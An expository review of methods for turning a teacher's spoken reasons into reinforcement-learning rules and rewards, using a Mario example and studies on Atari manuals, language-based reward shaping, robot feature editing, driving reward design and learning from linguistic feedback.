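Reasons have more force when they are used as rules, because rules can prevent the agent from taking an action at all. Baum and colleagues proposed such a design, and Dargasz (2025) built and tested one in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world where people sometimes fall into the water. It can push someone in by moving onto an occupied part of the bridge. When the agent violates a duty, a simulated judge gives the correct action and the reason for it, for example that the agent should rescue a person because they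 are in the water.

The program stores the teacher's reason as a rule and ranks it above the rules the agent was already following. If the rule forbids pushing people, the program removes dangerous moves from the agent's options, using a network that estimates the risk of each move. If the rule requires a rescue, the program hands control to a policy trained for that task. Once the network and the policy are ready, a new rule takes effect at the next opportunity, sooner than a penalty would.

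An agent can fail at its task if a rule is added only after training. On a map where a person permanently blocked one of two bridges, Dargasz first trained the agent without the rule against pushing. After she added the rule, the agent kept trying to cross the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 attempts. When she trained it with the rule in force, it used the other bridge and delivered the package every time. An agent that learns to play before its teacher explains what to avoid could get stuck in the same way.

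The design still depended on reward for carrying out the duties. Dargasz wrote the rescue reward by hand, and the agent received it only when nobody remained in the water. The agent had learned the right reason, but the reward defined a slightly different task, so the agent rescued the nearest person first. The judge expected it to start with whoever had fallen in first.

The reasons in the bridge world are also facts that already hold, such as a person being in the water, whereas the Mario reason concerns something that might happen, losing a life. A rule such as "if an enemy is ahead, jump" would leave out the lost life, the part of the reason that also applies to holes.

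### Can one number hold different reasons?

Baum and colleagues chose rules partly because they object to putting moral reasons into reward. In their view, this assumes that moral quality can be quantified and that a designer can settle how to combine it with the reward for the agent's ordinary task. The agent then chooses based on an estimate of total reward, which they consider a poor justification for a moral decision.

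Knoks and Slavkovik add that people usually have several reasons, of different kinds, for and against an action. For example, smoking a cigarette is pleasant but bad for your health, and a single number for smoking shows neither fact. Reasons such as promises and harms also don't seem to be just quantities that we can always add together.

The objection is weaker for the Mario sentence. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that a single number is less of a problem when an action can lead to outcomes with different rewards. With the penalty in place, jumping leads either to a flag worth 10 or to a lost life worth −5. The agent gets 8.5 only by averaging the two. A program can store the rewards separately and show how much each contributed to the decision.

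Reasons that don't name an outcome are harder to turn into useful reward. Suppose a teacher says, "Do not use the secret tunnel, because that is cheating." Using the tunnel is itself the cheating, not something that makes cheating more likely later. A program could penalise using the tunnel, but the penalty would reflect only the teacher's disapproval and wouldn't help the agent recognise a different way of cheating.

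One reply is to keep a separate reward for each kind of reason. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in which designers rank several values, and the agent maximises the reward for the highest value first, then the next, and so on. This allows different kinds of reasons, but the ranking stays the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other circumstances a promise might matter more than a child's welfare.

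Dargasz compared the rule-based agent with a multi-objective design that kept moral and practical rewards separate at first. An algorithm then found how much weight the moral rewards needed for the best-scoring behaviour to also be morally best. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the starting position, but covering every state required 3.56. In the hardest state, the agent was about to deliver the package and had to turn back to rescue someone. For training, she combined the rewards into a weighted sum, so this agent learned from a single number.

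Both agents delivered the package in all 1,000 test runs and rescued people in every run where someone ended up in the water. The rule-based agent pushed people off the bridge 44 times, while the agent trained on the weighted sum never did. The rule-based agent pushed people only when the duty to rescue conflicted with the duty not to push, and the judge had taught it to put rescue first. The weighted-sum agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time.

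The agent trained on the weighted sum also made more rescues, 874 compared with 631, but this is weaker evidence about the two designs. The person always fell in at the same place, and this agent learned to wait there. The rule-based agent often delivered the package before the fall. The rule-based agent would probably compare better if accidents were harder to predict.

The 44 pushes are a problem for the view that reasons of different kinds shouldn't be converted into numbers. Waiting one step did almost no harm and pushing someone into the river was serious, but a ranking of duties can't express how large that difference is. The rule-based agent also used the same ranking in every situation, which is the limitation that Knoks and Slavkovik find in the multi-objective work. The philosopher John Horty, whose logic Dargasz used, developed a version of it in which reasons can change the ranking,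 which might help.

Rules make it easier to see why the agent acted. Dargasz could inspect which duty the rule-based agent was following at any moment, but could judge the other agent only by the rewards it collected. A Mario teacher who wants to know whether the agent jumped to save a life or to score points would need a similar record.

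## Recognising the named outcome in the agent's experience

To penalise Mario for losing a life, a program has to check at every step whether he has just lost one. The agent then learns to avoid whatever makes the program report a lost life, which may differ from what the teacher meant.

Such a detector can miss a death or detect one when Mario is unhurt. It can also respond at the wrong moment, so the penalty follows an action that had nothing to do with the death.

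### Counters and hand-written rules

Many games count the player's lives. A program can compare the count before and after each step and report a lost life whenever the count drops. The program must be able to read the count from the game's memory or from the screen. If the game has such a counter, there is little reason to use another method.

A counter can still lag behind the event. Suppose the game plays a 60-step animation after Mario touches the enemy, and only then takes a life. With the Mario study's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 5 that arrives 60 steps late counts for only about 0.23 at the moment of the mistake. Counters also exist only for outcomes the game's designers chose to count. A teacher who says "Jump now, so you do not get stuck behind the pipe" names an outcome that probably has no counter.

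A programmer can instead write a rule about the objects on the screen, for example that Mario loses a life when his outline overlaps an enemy's. The program then has to identify and locate each object. The overlap rule would miss every death in a hole, the most common kind in the Mario study. It would also wrongly report a death whenever Mario successfully jumped on an enemy, because he has to touch the enemy to do so.

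In the small game, false alarms of this kind can reverse what the agent learns. If the penalty is 10, jumping is worth 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 with a correct detector. If the rule fires on every contact, Mario is penalised on every jump, so jumping is worth 9 − 10 = −1 and standing still is better. The programmer can fix this by exempting contact from above, but has to know the game well enough to think of it.

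### Rewards from Atari manuals

The system in *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to the 2017 proposal. It uses a contact rule and the instruction manuals of four Atari games to generate extra reward.

Their program first asks general questions about the manual, such as "What is the objective of the game?", and a language model picks out the passages that answer them. The program also selects ten important objects from the text and asks what happens when the player hits each one. A second language model receives these answers and answers yes or no to a question about each object, such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" During play, a rule checks whether the box around the player overlaps the box around an object. When they overlap, the agent receives +5 if the answer for that object was yes and −5 if it was no.

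The second model can combine a causal claim and a value claim from different parts of a manual. The Skiing manual states in one place that hitting an obstacle loses the player time and in another that the aim is to finish in the shortest time. It never states outright that hitting a tree is bad, so the model has to infer this, much as a program would have to infer from the Mario sentence that losing a life is bad.

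Finding the objects was harder than reading the manual. In the game Skiing, Wu and colleagues used one program to draw boxes around objects and another to name them. The first program sometimes put the skier and a tree in a single box, which the second labelled "tree", so the agent wasn't penalised for the collision. The first program also missed a flag next to the skier, so the agent got no reward for reaching it. Skiing has a plain white background and distinct objects, so it should be one of the easier games for recognising objects.

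For Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the researchers avoided the problem by calculating the objects' positions from the game's memory. They labelled about 15 frames by hand and fitted a formula that converts memory values into coordinates. This method fails when several objects of the same kind are on the screen, as with the trees in Skiing.

They also changed these three games so that the agent received its score only at the end, which makes learning from the environment reward much harder. The table shows the scores for two learning algorithms, A2C and the more advanced Agent57.

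| | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

The Breakout result for A2C is doubtful because a second set of results, averaged over three runs, gives a score of −4.5 with the manual, and Breakout scores can't be negative. In Skiing, the agent with the manual performed 60 per cent better than random play, but Agent57, trained on far more frames, did much better.

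With the normal scoring restored, the manual no longer improved the final scores. Wu and colleagues report that it still sped up training, but they label the supporting figures as coming from the delayed version. The lack of improvement makes sense if the ordinary rewards already cover the outcomes the manual describes as good or bad. The experiments are therefore evidence that text can supply a missing reward, but much weaker evidence that it helps when the reward is already informative.

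The system also applies a single answer to every object of the same type. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player loses a life by touching a ghost, except after eating a power pellet, when touching one earns points. A fixed reward of −5 for touching a ghost would discourage the agent in both cases. And because the penalty depends on contact, the agent in Skiing is penalised for hitting a tree whether or not it loses any time.

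### When most alarms are false

Detectors that judge images or text make mistakes, and when the event they look for is rare, most of their alarms can be false. Suppose Mario loses a life in 1 per cent of steps, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the losses and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other steps. In 10,000 steps, it catches 95 of the 100 losses and raises 198 false alarms in the remaining 9,900 steps. About two thirds of its 293 alarms are false, even though it is right in almost 98 per cent of all steps.

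The effect of false alarms on the agent depends on where they occur. If they are spread evenly and the penalty is 5, the average penalty is 0.1 for an ordinary step and 4.75 for a fatal one. The agent still has good reason to avoid dying, but the small penalties add up. In a level that takes 150 steps, Mario would lose about 15 to false alarms and gain 10 for reaching the flag, for a total of about −5. If he died on the first step and the game ended there, he would lose only 4.75, so dying at once would be slightly better than finishing.

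A stricter detector might be better even if it missed more deaths. One that caught 80 per cent of deaths and gave false alarms in 0.1 per cent of other steps would raise about 90 alarms, 10 of them false. The penalty over 150 steps would fall from 15 to 0.75.

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies noisy rewards in language model training, notes that AI-produced labels can contain systematic biases as well as random noise. If a detector consistently confuses a successful jump with a collision, more play won't average out the error. It is therefore worth checking the detector's error rate separately for each type of action rather than relying on its overall accuracy.

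### Classifiers trained on words and behaviour

Researchers can collect examples of play with descriptions and train a program to recognise when the two match, instead of writing rules. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) did this with a system called LEARN, which they tested on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

Researchers cut recordings of people playing a game into 2,708 three-second clips and asked online workers what they would tell a friend to do to play that way. Removing bad answers left 6,870 descriptions. The program represents a stretch of play as a list of 18 numbers, one for each action in the game, giving the share of steps on which the player took that action. If an agent moves left on six steps out of ten, jumps left on three and does nothing on one, the list contains 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and fifteen zeros.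 A neural network learned from matching and mismatched pairs of descriptions and lists to estimate the probability that a pair matches.

While the agent plays, LEARN compares the instruction with the actions so far. It subtracts the probability that they are unrelated from the probability that they are related, which gives a score φ between −1 and 1. With f_t as the list of action shares at step t, the extra reward is:

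$$R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1})$$

If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and γ is 0.95, the agent receives an extra reward of 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.275. This is potential-based shaping, which adds reward based on the difference between successive scores and leaves the best policy unchanged. LEARN can therefore speed up learning, but if a game's reward ignores lost lives, LEARN can't make avoiding them part of the best policy.

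In 15 tasks with a reward only for reaching the goal, agents completed an average of 1,529 episodes with LEARN and 903 without it over 500,000 steps. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and slower in one. The instructions for the slower task included "Jump once then down", and the network generally had trouble telling which action "jump" meant, because players usually jump while moving left or right and people use the same word for all these actions. The same problem would arise with a Mario teacher, whose most common instruction would be "jump".

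Goyal and colleagues explain why LEARN can't use an instruction such as "avoid the skulls". Its reward depends only on the agent's past actions, not on the objects in the game. An agent that jumps left over a skull and one that jumps left into it have taken the same actions, so LEARN gives them the same reward. "You lose a life" doesn't correspond to any action, because it describes something that happens to the player.

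A classifier that looks at states could do better. Luketina and colleagues describe a method by Bahdanau and others that starts from examples of states in which an instruction has been fulfilled. The classifier learns to distinguish these from the states the agent visits, and the agent gets a reward when it reaches a state that the classifier can't tell apart from the examples. For the Mario sentence, the examples would be moments just after a death, and the agent would get a penalty instead of a reward. But the method assumes that none of the agent's own states are examples of the outcome. That assumption would be wrong every time Mario died, and a classifier trained on the wrong labels could start to miss deaths.

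Some games describe what happens in words, so the program doesn't have to interpret pictures. Deshpande and Fleisig (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward based on whether a text game's description sounded good or bad. One game describes the player as having broken both ankles but gives no reward or penalty for it. In the Mario study, sentiment analysis often went wrong because teachers mention bad outcomes when recommending good actions. Tone is a more reliable guide in text games because the text describes what has just happened to the player.

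The researchers trained the program on 524 won and 524 lost games and on chat messages from people playing other games. On one of the two datasets, its positive labels were right 95 per cent of the time and it found 85 per cent of the positive cases. On the other, the figures were 84 and 68 per cent. The extra reward improved the agent's scores only under some conditions. It worked better when the program ignored its own scores between −0.7 and 0.7, where its labels were least certain. The researchers also kept the reward to a tenth of the score, because larger amounts drew the agent away from its task.

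### Models that judge images against a sentence

Vision-language models are trained on pictures or videos together with text, so they can compare a scene with a sentence without a separate program for each object. In principle, such a model could score how well "Mario loses a life" fits the last few frames of the game, without needing a counter or a list of objects. But the score measures resemblance, so it can be high even when Mario hasn't lost a life.

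Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested two reward systems based on such models, which had been further trained on expert play. They used Montezuma's Revenge, the Minecraft-like game Crafter and a set of navigation tasks called Minigrid. Each system converted the agent's behaviour and an instruction into lists of numbers and gave more reward when the two lists were more similar. In all three environments, the agents scored lower with the extra reward than with the environment reward alone. In Minigrid, an agent without the extra reward scored 24.9, while those with it scored 12.4 and 19.4.

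The rewards often came at the wrong place or time. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that were supposed to fetch a key also received rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, the system sometimes gave the reward before the agent reached the goal, and sometimes failed to register that it had arrived. The scores also stayed high when the researchers reordered the steps of an instruction incorrectly or added "do not".

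Because of the problem with "do not", a model given the whole phrase "you do not lose a life" may give a high score to a scene in which Mario dies. It is safer to ask the model about "Mario loses a life" and store separately that the teacher wants to avoid it. Newer models may handle negation better than the small ones in this study, but a detector built this way doesn't need to rely on that.

Huang and colleagues also compared the effects of false and missing rewards. They gave one agent only some of the correct rewards for the parts of a task. Another agent received all of them, plus a small, one-time reward of 0.1 at some other locations. The false rewards did more damage. According to their analysis, a false reward makes a state look better than it is, while a missing reward leads to a more cautious estimate.

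The same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for a penalty, so the evidence from positive rewards isn't a good reason to tolerate missed deaths. A missed death makes a dangerous state look safe, and an agent maximising its reward will tend to find such gaps. If the detector recognises deaths by enemies but not by falling, the agent may learn to escape enemies by jumping into holes. False alarms can still do harm, as they did with the contact rule, so a designer has to watch for both errors.

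To reduce false rewards, the researchers gave the full reward only once, when the model's score passed a threshold set from correct examples. They also reduced the reward for instructions that the model seemed to recognise all the time. With both changes, the weaker system's Minigrid score rose from 12.4 to 37.5, but its Crafter score fell from 9.4 to about 8. A penalty for losing a life would need a slightly different rule, since Mario can die more than once. The program could apply the penalty once per death, then block it until he restarts.

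### Letting a language model write the detector

A language model can write the program that calculates the reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) expresses the idea in two lines, where g is a description of the goal and "info" is information about the environment:

$$\text{code}^g \sim \text{LLM}(g, \text{info}), \qquad r^g(s) = \text{code}^g(s)$$

For the Mario sentence, the language model might write a short function that returns −5 if the number of lives has fallen and 0 otherwise. The model chooses the variable and the rule, but the code is still a counter or a rule about objects, with the same weaknesses as one written by a person. If the model isn't given the number of lives, it may use something similar, such as Mario's size or health.

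According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, such code must compile, run and reflect what the original words meant. A computer can check the first two, but code that penalises the wrong event runs without any error message, so someone has to check its meaning another way. One practical test, before the agent learns from the code, is to run it on recorded games and look at the moments when it is triggered.

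Language models can write good reward code. In *Text2Touch* (2025), they wrote reward functions for training a robot hand to rotate objects by touch. In simulation, these functions consistently outperformed a reward designed by people, with about a tenth as many variables and a quarter as many lines of code. The models improved the functions over five rounds in an automated loop, without a teacher explaining what was wrong, so this is evidence about writing code for a known task, which is easier than working out what a person cares about.

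*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) says that Text2Reward and REvolve use human feedback to develop reward code, and describes the need for this feedback as a drawback. It is less of a drawback when a teacher is already giving feedback in the form of reasons.

### Outcomes the agent has no feature for

Sometimes the outcome a teacher names depends on something the agent's reward doesn't measure. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents a system called FLEX that adds the missing measurement when a person corrects a robot. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to each object. FLEX uses language to decide which features belong in the sum and separately estimates their weights from demonstrations.

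Suppose a robot carrying coffee passes over a laptop and its user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, first checks whether the existing features account for this correction. If they don't, it proposes a new one, such as the distance to the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it. It then infers the purpose of the correction and may broaden the feature to cover all electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl.

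The researchers compared FLEX with simpler systems in seven small navigation tasks, scored from 0 (the worst possible behaviour) to 1 (the best). FLEX's average scores for the tasks ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. A system that could only add features fell to 0.59 in two tasks, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once varied from 0.64 to 0.99. In separate tests of the three steps, FLEX made mistakes in 8.6 per cent of attempts to add a feature, 5.7 per cent of attempts to broaden one and 3.8 per cent of attempts to remove one.

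Twelve people then gave a simulated robot arm five corrections in each of three tasks. They rated FLEX higher than the study's two other systems for understanding what they meant. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm and found that FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. The researchers had assigned the participants their preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, so its designers expect it to do worse with personal or unusual preferences.

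This is the nearest recent work to writing reward code from a teacher's reasons, because a correction like the one about the laptop names the outcome to avoid. However, FLEX measures how close the robot comes to the laptop rather than detecting that outcome. A robot would do badly on this feature for carrying the cup safely past the laptop, but not for spilling coffee on the table. The experiments also supplied a list of objects with their positions and properties, including the fact that a laptop is electronic. A robot in a real kitchen would have to recognise all this for itself.

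A similar system could have added speed to the Mario agent's state, which lacked it. If a teacher said "Take a run-up, so you do not fall in", a language model could write code that calculates speed from Mario's position in successive frames. If the reward used speed, the code would also have to add it to the agent's state. Otherwise the agent would be rewarded for a difference it couldn't observe.

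FLEX also does not use everything people tell it. If the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the system registers only that the laptop matters, not the request to give the laptop more weight.

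## Setting the sign and size of the reward

Once a program can detect a lost life, it needs a reward value for that event. "So you do not lose a life" shows that the value should be negative but not how large it should be, since a teacher could use the same words whether a lost life is a nuisance or a disaster. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in their Atari system by giving every good contact +5 and every bad one −5.

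The size of the reward often makes no difference. In the small game that ends when Mario dies, he should jump on the enemy whether the penalty is 0, 5 or 50. The size becomes a problem when the penalty is so large that he does better not to try.

### When a penalty makes Mario hide

Suppose Mario can also retreat, which ends the game safely with a reward of 0. If c is the penalty for dying, jumping with a 90 per cent chance of survival is worth 9 − 0.1c. This is more than 0 as long as the penalty is below 90. Against a harder enemy, which Mario survives only 40 per cent of the time, jumping is worth 4 − 0.6c, and the limit is about 6.7. For any chance of survival p, jumping is better than retreating if

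$$c < \frac{10p}{1-p}$$

Suppose half the enemies Mario meets are easy and half are hard, and each encounter is a separate game. The size of the penalty then determines which enemies he should face.

| Penalty for dying | What Mario should do | Deaths per 100 encounters | Average reward from the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6.7 | Jump on both kinds of enemy | 35 | 6.5 |
| 6.7 to 90 | Jump on easy enemies, retreat from hard ones | 5 | 4.5 |
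| Above 90 | Retreat from both | 0 | 0 |

Penalties of 10 and 80 lead to the same behaviour, but penalties of 6 and 7 lead to different behaviour. A rough figure is therefore good enough unless it is close to one of the limits, but the limits depend on the game, and the teacher's sentence doesn't indicate what they are. Deducting reward for retreating raises the limits but doesn't remove them. If retreating reduced the reward by 3, Mario would give up on the hard enemy at a penalty of about 11.7 and on the easy one at 120.

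Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes a program that used a short recording of a person playing a game to find numbers in the game's memory that tended to go up, such as the score. It then searched for button presses that would make those numbers rise. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

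This was a search program with no explicit penalty for losing, so it isn't a direct test of the retreat calculation. But in both cases, a loss could be put off forever without penalty. Pausing may even have registered as progress. When the program paused in another game, Bubble Bobble, Murphy suspected that some of the numbers it tracked, such as the position in the music, were still rising.

In Super Mario Bros., the same program made the opposite mistake and jumped into the first pit of a level. Murphy thinks this was partly because its objective didn't include the number of lives and dying only set Mario back by one screen. In Bubble Bobble, it wasted lives at first and paused only when it was on its last one. The same objective can therefore make a program reckless while the player can restart, then make it pause when the next death would end the game.

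### Penalties that are too small

Designers of self-driving cars face the same choice, since a car can avoid every crash by staying parked. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten papers and could calculate the total rewards for nine. In seven of those, a drive that crashed halfway to the destination earned more reward than leaving the car parked.

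In the other two, staying parked scored higher than a guaranteed crash, but the crash penalty was still small. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function favoured staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest still favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety isn't the right standard.

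How researchers chose these numbers may be part of the explanation. Eight of the teams described their process, and all eight adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This fits the penalty to one learning algorithm at one stage of training, so it may not reflect how bad a crash is.

It may be better to start with a small penalty, because the agent's chance of survival depends on its skill. Suppose a beginner survives only 40 per cent of its jumps onto the easy enemy, and the penalty is 20. A jump is then worth −8 on average, so the agent learns to retreat. With practice it could have reached 90 per cent, where a jump is worth 7, but it has stopped practising. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a driving agent can get stuck like this. They suggest starting it with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the agent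 improves. The temporary +2000 from the Mario study might also help, since it makes the agent practise the jump whatever the penalty is.

### Estimating weights from what teachers say

Teachers' word choices hint at the size of the reward, since "terrible" is stronger than "not great". Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) used such hints in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* to estimate what a teacher wants. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the robot system FLEX, but their program estimates the weights from comments instead of demonstrations. For Mario, the number of lives lost could be a feature, and its weight would be the penalty for each one.

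Their program splits a message at its punctuation marks and gives each piece a sentiment score, negative for criticism and positive for praise. It then identifies the features each piece refers to, based on the type of comment. "Good job" refers to everything the agent has just done, "Top left would have been better" to the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" to anything yellow. The researchers trained a classifier on 685 labelled comments to tell these types apart. They also wrote lists of words for colours, shapes and corners.

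The last step is a linear regression, which looks for the weights that best explain the scores:

$$\zeta = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + \text{noise}$$

Here ζ (zeta) is the sentiment score of a comment, f₁ is the extent to which the comment concerns feature 1, and w₁ is the weight of that feature. The method starts with a guess of 0 for every weight and a prior variance, which measures how uncertain that guess is. Each comment updates the guesses and makes them more certain. If a teacher praises several runs that have only a pink square in common, the weight for pink squares goes up even if the teacher never mentions them.

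To collect realistic examples of teaching, the researchers paired up 208 people online. One person, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and pick up coloured shapes, without seeing what they were worth. The other, the teacher, could see the values, which ranged from −10 to 10, and sent chat messages afterwards. The 104 pairs played ten rounds each, which produced 1,040 messages. About 63 per cent of rounds included praise or criticism of what the learner had done, 34 per cent a description such as "pink squares are good", and 6 per cent an instruction. Teachers described the shapes early on and moved to praise as their learners improved.

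Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners. The literal learner used the regression as described. The pragmatic learner also assumed that when people name something without comment, they mean it is good, and that anything they leave unmentioned probably isn't worth having. The third learner was a small neural network trained on the messages between people to predict the weights directly. Another 148 people each taught one of the three. The scores are percentages of the highest possible total, averaged over ten rounds.

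| Learner | Score with a live teacher |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner was reliably better than the literal one, but the difference between the literal learner and the network could easily be due to chance. The human figure comes from the original pairs, who also saw the score after each round, which the programs did not.

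Both pragmatic assumptions suit a game about what to pick up, but they would be risky in Mario. If a teacher shouted "Hole!", the agent would learn that holes are good. If the teacher never mentioned the flag because the goal seemed obvious, the agent would learn that the flag has negative value. The neural network mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data, and "losing a life is bad" is a negative description.

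The scores also don't show whether the program can put rewards on the right scale. The Mario proposal needs this, because the penalty for losing a life has to be on the same scale as the 10 for the flag. In the study, the learner only had to choose which objects to collect, and doubling all the weights would leave the best choice unchanged. A program could therefore do well by being right about which objects were good and which were better, even if its weights were on the wrong scale. There are signs of this in the study's examples, where the program scored "I think Yellow is bad" at −16, although nothing in the game was worth less than −10.

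### The regression by hand

For example, suppose the reward has a single feature, losing a life, with weight w. The starting guess for w is 0, and the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. The teacher says "Losing a life is bad", which the program scores as −1. Because the starting guess and the score are equally uncertain, the estimate of w is halfway between them, at −0.5.

If the teacher says it again, the estimate becomes −0.67. After n repetitions it is

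$$\hat{w} = -\frac{n}{n+1}$$

so ten repetitions give −0.91. The program treats every repetition as fresh evidence about the size of the weight. But a teacher may repeat the sentence because the agent keeps dying, not because dying is worse than it sounded the first time. An agent that learns slowly would then end up with a larger penalty than one that learns quickly from the same teacher.

The estimate can never go below −1, unlike a penalty that is added again for every sentence. Sumers and colleagues used a prior variance of 25 and a noise variance of 0.5, which give the teacher's sentences far more weight than the program's starting guess. One sentence about a single feature moves the estimate 98 per cent of the way to the score, and a second moves it to 99 per cent. Repeating a sentence therefore changes little, but misreading even one moves the estimate almost all the way to the wrong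 score.

A program can easily misread the full Mario sentence, "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life". Suppose it scores the sentence as +1 because the advice is good. The sentence mentions two features, "enemy jumped on" and "life lost", and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The regression therefore gives each a weight of +0.33, which rewards the agent for losing a life.

In the game where Mario restarts after each death, this is enough to make the agent learn to walk into enemies, even though the teacher recommended jumping to stay alive. An agent that always walks into the enemy dies four times on average before reaching the flag, for a total of 10 + 4 × 0.33, or about 11.3. One that always jumps gets about 10.4.

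More statements from the teacher can correct this, but only slowly. If the teacher adds "Losing a life is bad", scored as −1, the weight for losing a life falls to −0.2. The sign is now right, but the weight is less than half as strong as it would have been without the first sentence. If the program instead attaches a negative score to "life lost" alone, the weight is −0.5 from the start.

### When to describe and when to instruct

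In the study with the coloured shapes, the pragmatic learner learned more from descriptions than from any other type of comment. Given one type of message at a time and tested on 100 new levels, it scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with praise and criticism, and 31.7 with instructions. This suggests that at least some learners may learn more from the reason in a teacher's sentence than from the instruction that comes with it.

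In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out which learners those are. In their example, a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and texture. The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "spotted is +1". An instruction identifies the best mushroom in the current patch. In a patch without that mushroom, the instruction doesn't help, and the tourist picks at random.

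The choice depends on how many patches the tourist will visit with this one piece of advice. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H, and use it to measure how independently the learner has to act. The usefulness of a piece of advice is then

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}$$

where U_present is the reward it leads to in the current patch and U_future is the average over all the patches the tourist might come across later.

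Suppose an instruction yields a reward of 2 in the current patch and an average of 0.3 in later ones, while a description yields 1.5 now and 1 later. A tourist visiting one patch does better with the instruction. Over four patches, the instruction averages about 0.7 per patch and the description about 1.1.

In the simulations, an ideal guide also talked about different things as the horizon grew. With a short horizon, it talked about the best mushroom in view. With a longer one, it warned about blue, which had a very low value. With the longest, it described green, which was irrelevant to the current patch but mattered most across all patches.

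Independence favours descriptions because an agent acting on its own usually meets more varied situations. If every patch held the same three mushrooms, one instruction would be enough for all of the tourist's visits. In Mario, "jump" is enough for an agent that only ever meets the same enemy, but an agent that also meets holes and shells needs to know that losing a life is bad. Having more options in the current situation favours instructions. With more mushrooms to choose from, a single description is less likely to identify the best one, so instructions become more useful for a tourist visiting only one patch.

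An experiment in which 99 participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice broadly confirmed this. People preferred instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist was visiting two or four. This is encouraging for learning from reasons in general, because it suggests that people adjust what they say to how much the learner will have to do alone.

In the mushroom game, the tourist can see which mushrooms are spotted and gets the reward as soon as he picks one. Mario is harder because an agent that knows only that losing a life is bad still needs the instruction until it has learned what kills Mario.

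Unlike ordinary reasons, the guides' descriptions included a number. The researchers expected guides to exaggerate, because calling a +1 feature +2 would often push the tourist towards better mushrooms. But participants regularly chose the true value even when an exaggeration would have earned more, which suggests that people answer honestly when asked for a size. However, the participants had learned the true values beforehand, while a Mario teacher has no table of values to consult. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed to give the true value in at least seven of eight test questions.

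### Finding the size

The simplest remedy is to ask the teacher about a trade-off. Knox and colleagues test a reward function by finding its indifference point, the chance of success at which taking a risk is worth as much as playing safe. A program can instead get the indifference point from the teacher and use it to calculate the penalty for failure. It could ask, "How good would Mario's chances have to be before you would want him to try?" If the teacher says 80 per cent, and success earns 10 while failure carries a penalty of c, then 10 × 0.8 = 0.2 × c, so the penalty is 40.

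This question also avoids double counting. A teacher who cares only about the flag would tell Mario to try at any odds, since he has nothing else to lose, and the calculation would correctly give a penalty of 0. However, high answers are hard to tell apart, and small differences between them change the penalty a lot. An answer of 90 per cent gives a penalty of 90, 95 per cent gives 190, and 99 per cent gives 990.

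Teachers might find it easier to describe a trade-off, such as how many coins they would give up to save a life. If they would give up three coins and each coin gives a reward of 10, the penalty for losing a life is 30. For driving, Knox and colleagues propose money as the unit of reward. A penalty set this way is accurate only if the coin reward is, and it may count the lost chance of reaching the flag twice.

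Choosing between two options takes less thought than naming a number. If a teacher would rather Mario jump than retreat when he has a 60 per cent chance of surviving the jump, that implies a penalty for dying below 15. If the same teacher prefers a retreat at 50 per cent, the penalty is above 10. The choices have to involve a trade-off, because preferring a video of Mario retreating to one of him dying only confirms that the reward for dying is negative. A model can also learn weights from many such comparisons.

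The teacher's original advice is also a comparison. A teacher who recommends jumping on the easy enemy when Mario could retreat seems to accept a 10 per cent risk of death, which puts the penalty below 90. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that makes this kind of inference in the mushroom game. It works out both which values would have led a sensible guide to give an instruction and how far ahead the guide was probably thinking. Using the participants' advice, this learner earned an average of 0.94 in future patches, compared with 0.79 for a learner that took the advice literally. The whole gain came from instructions, and the inferences made the learner slightly worse on descriptions.

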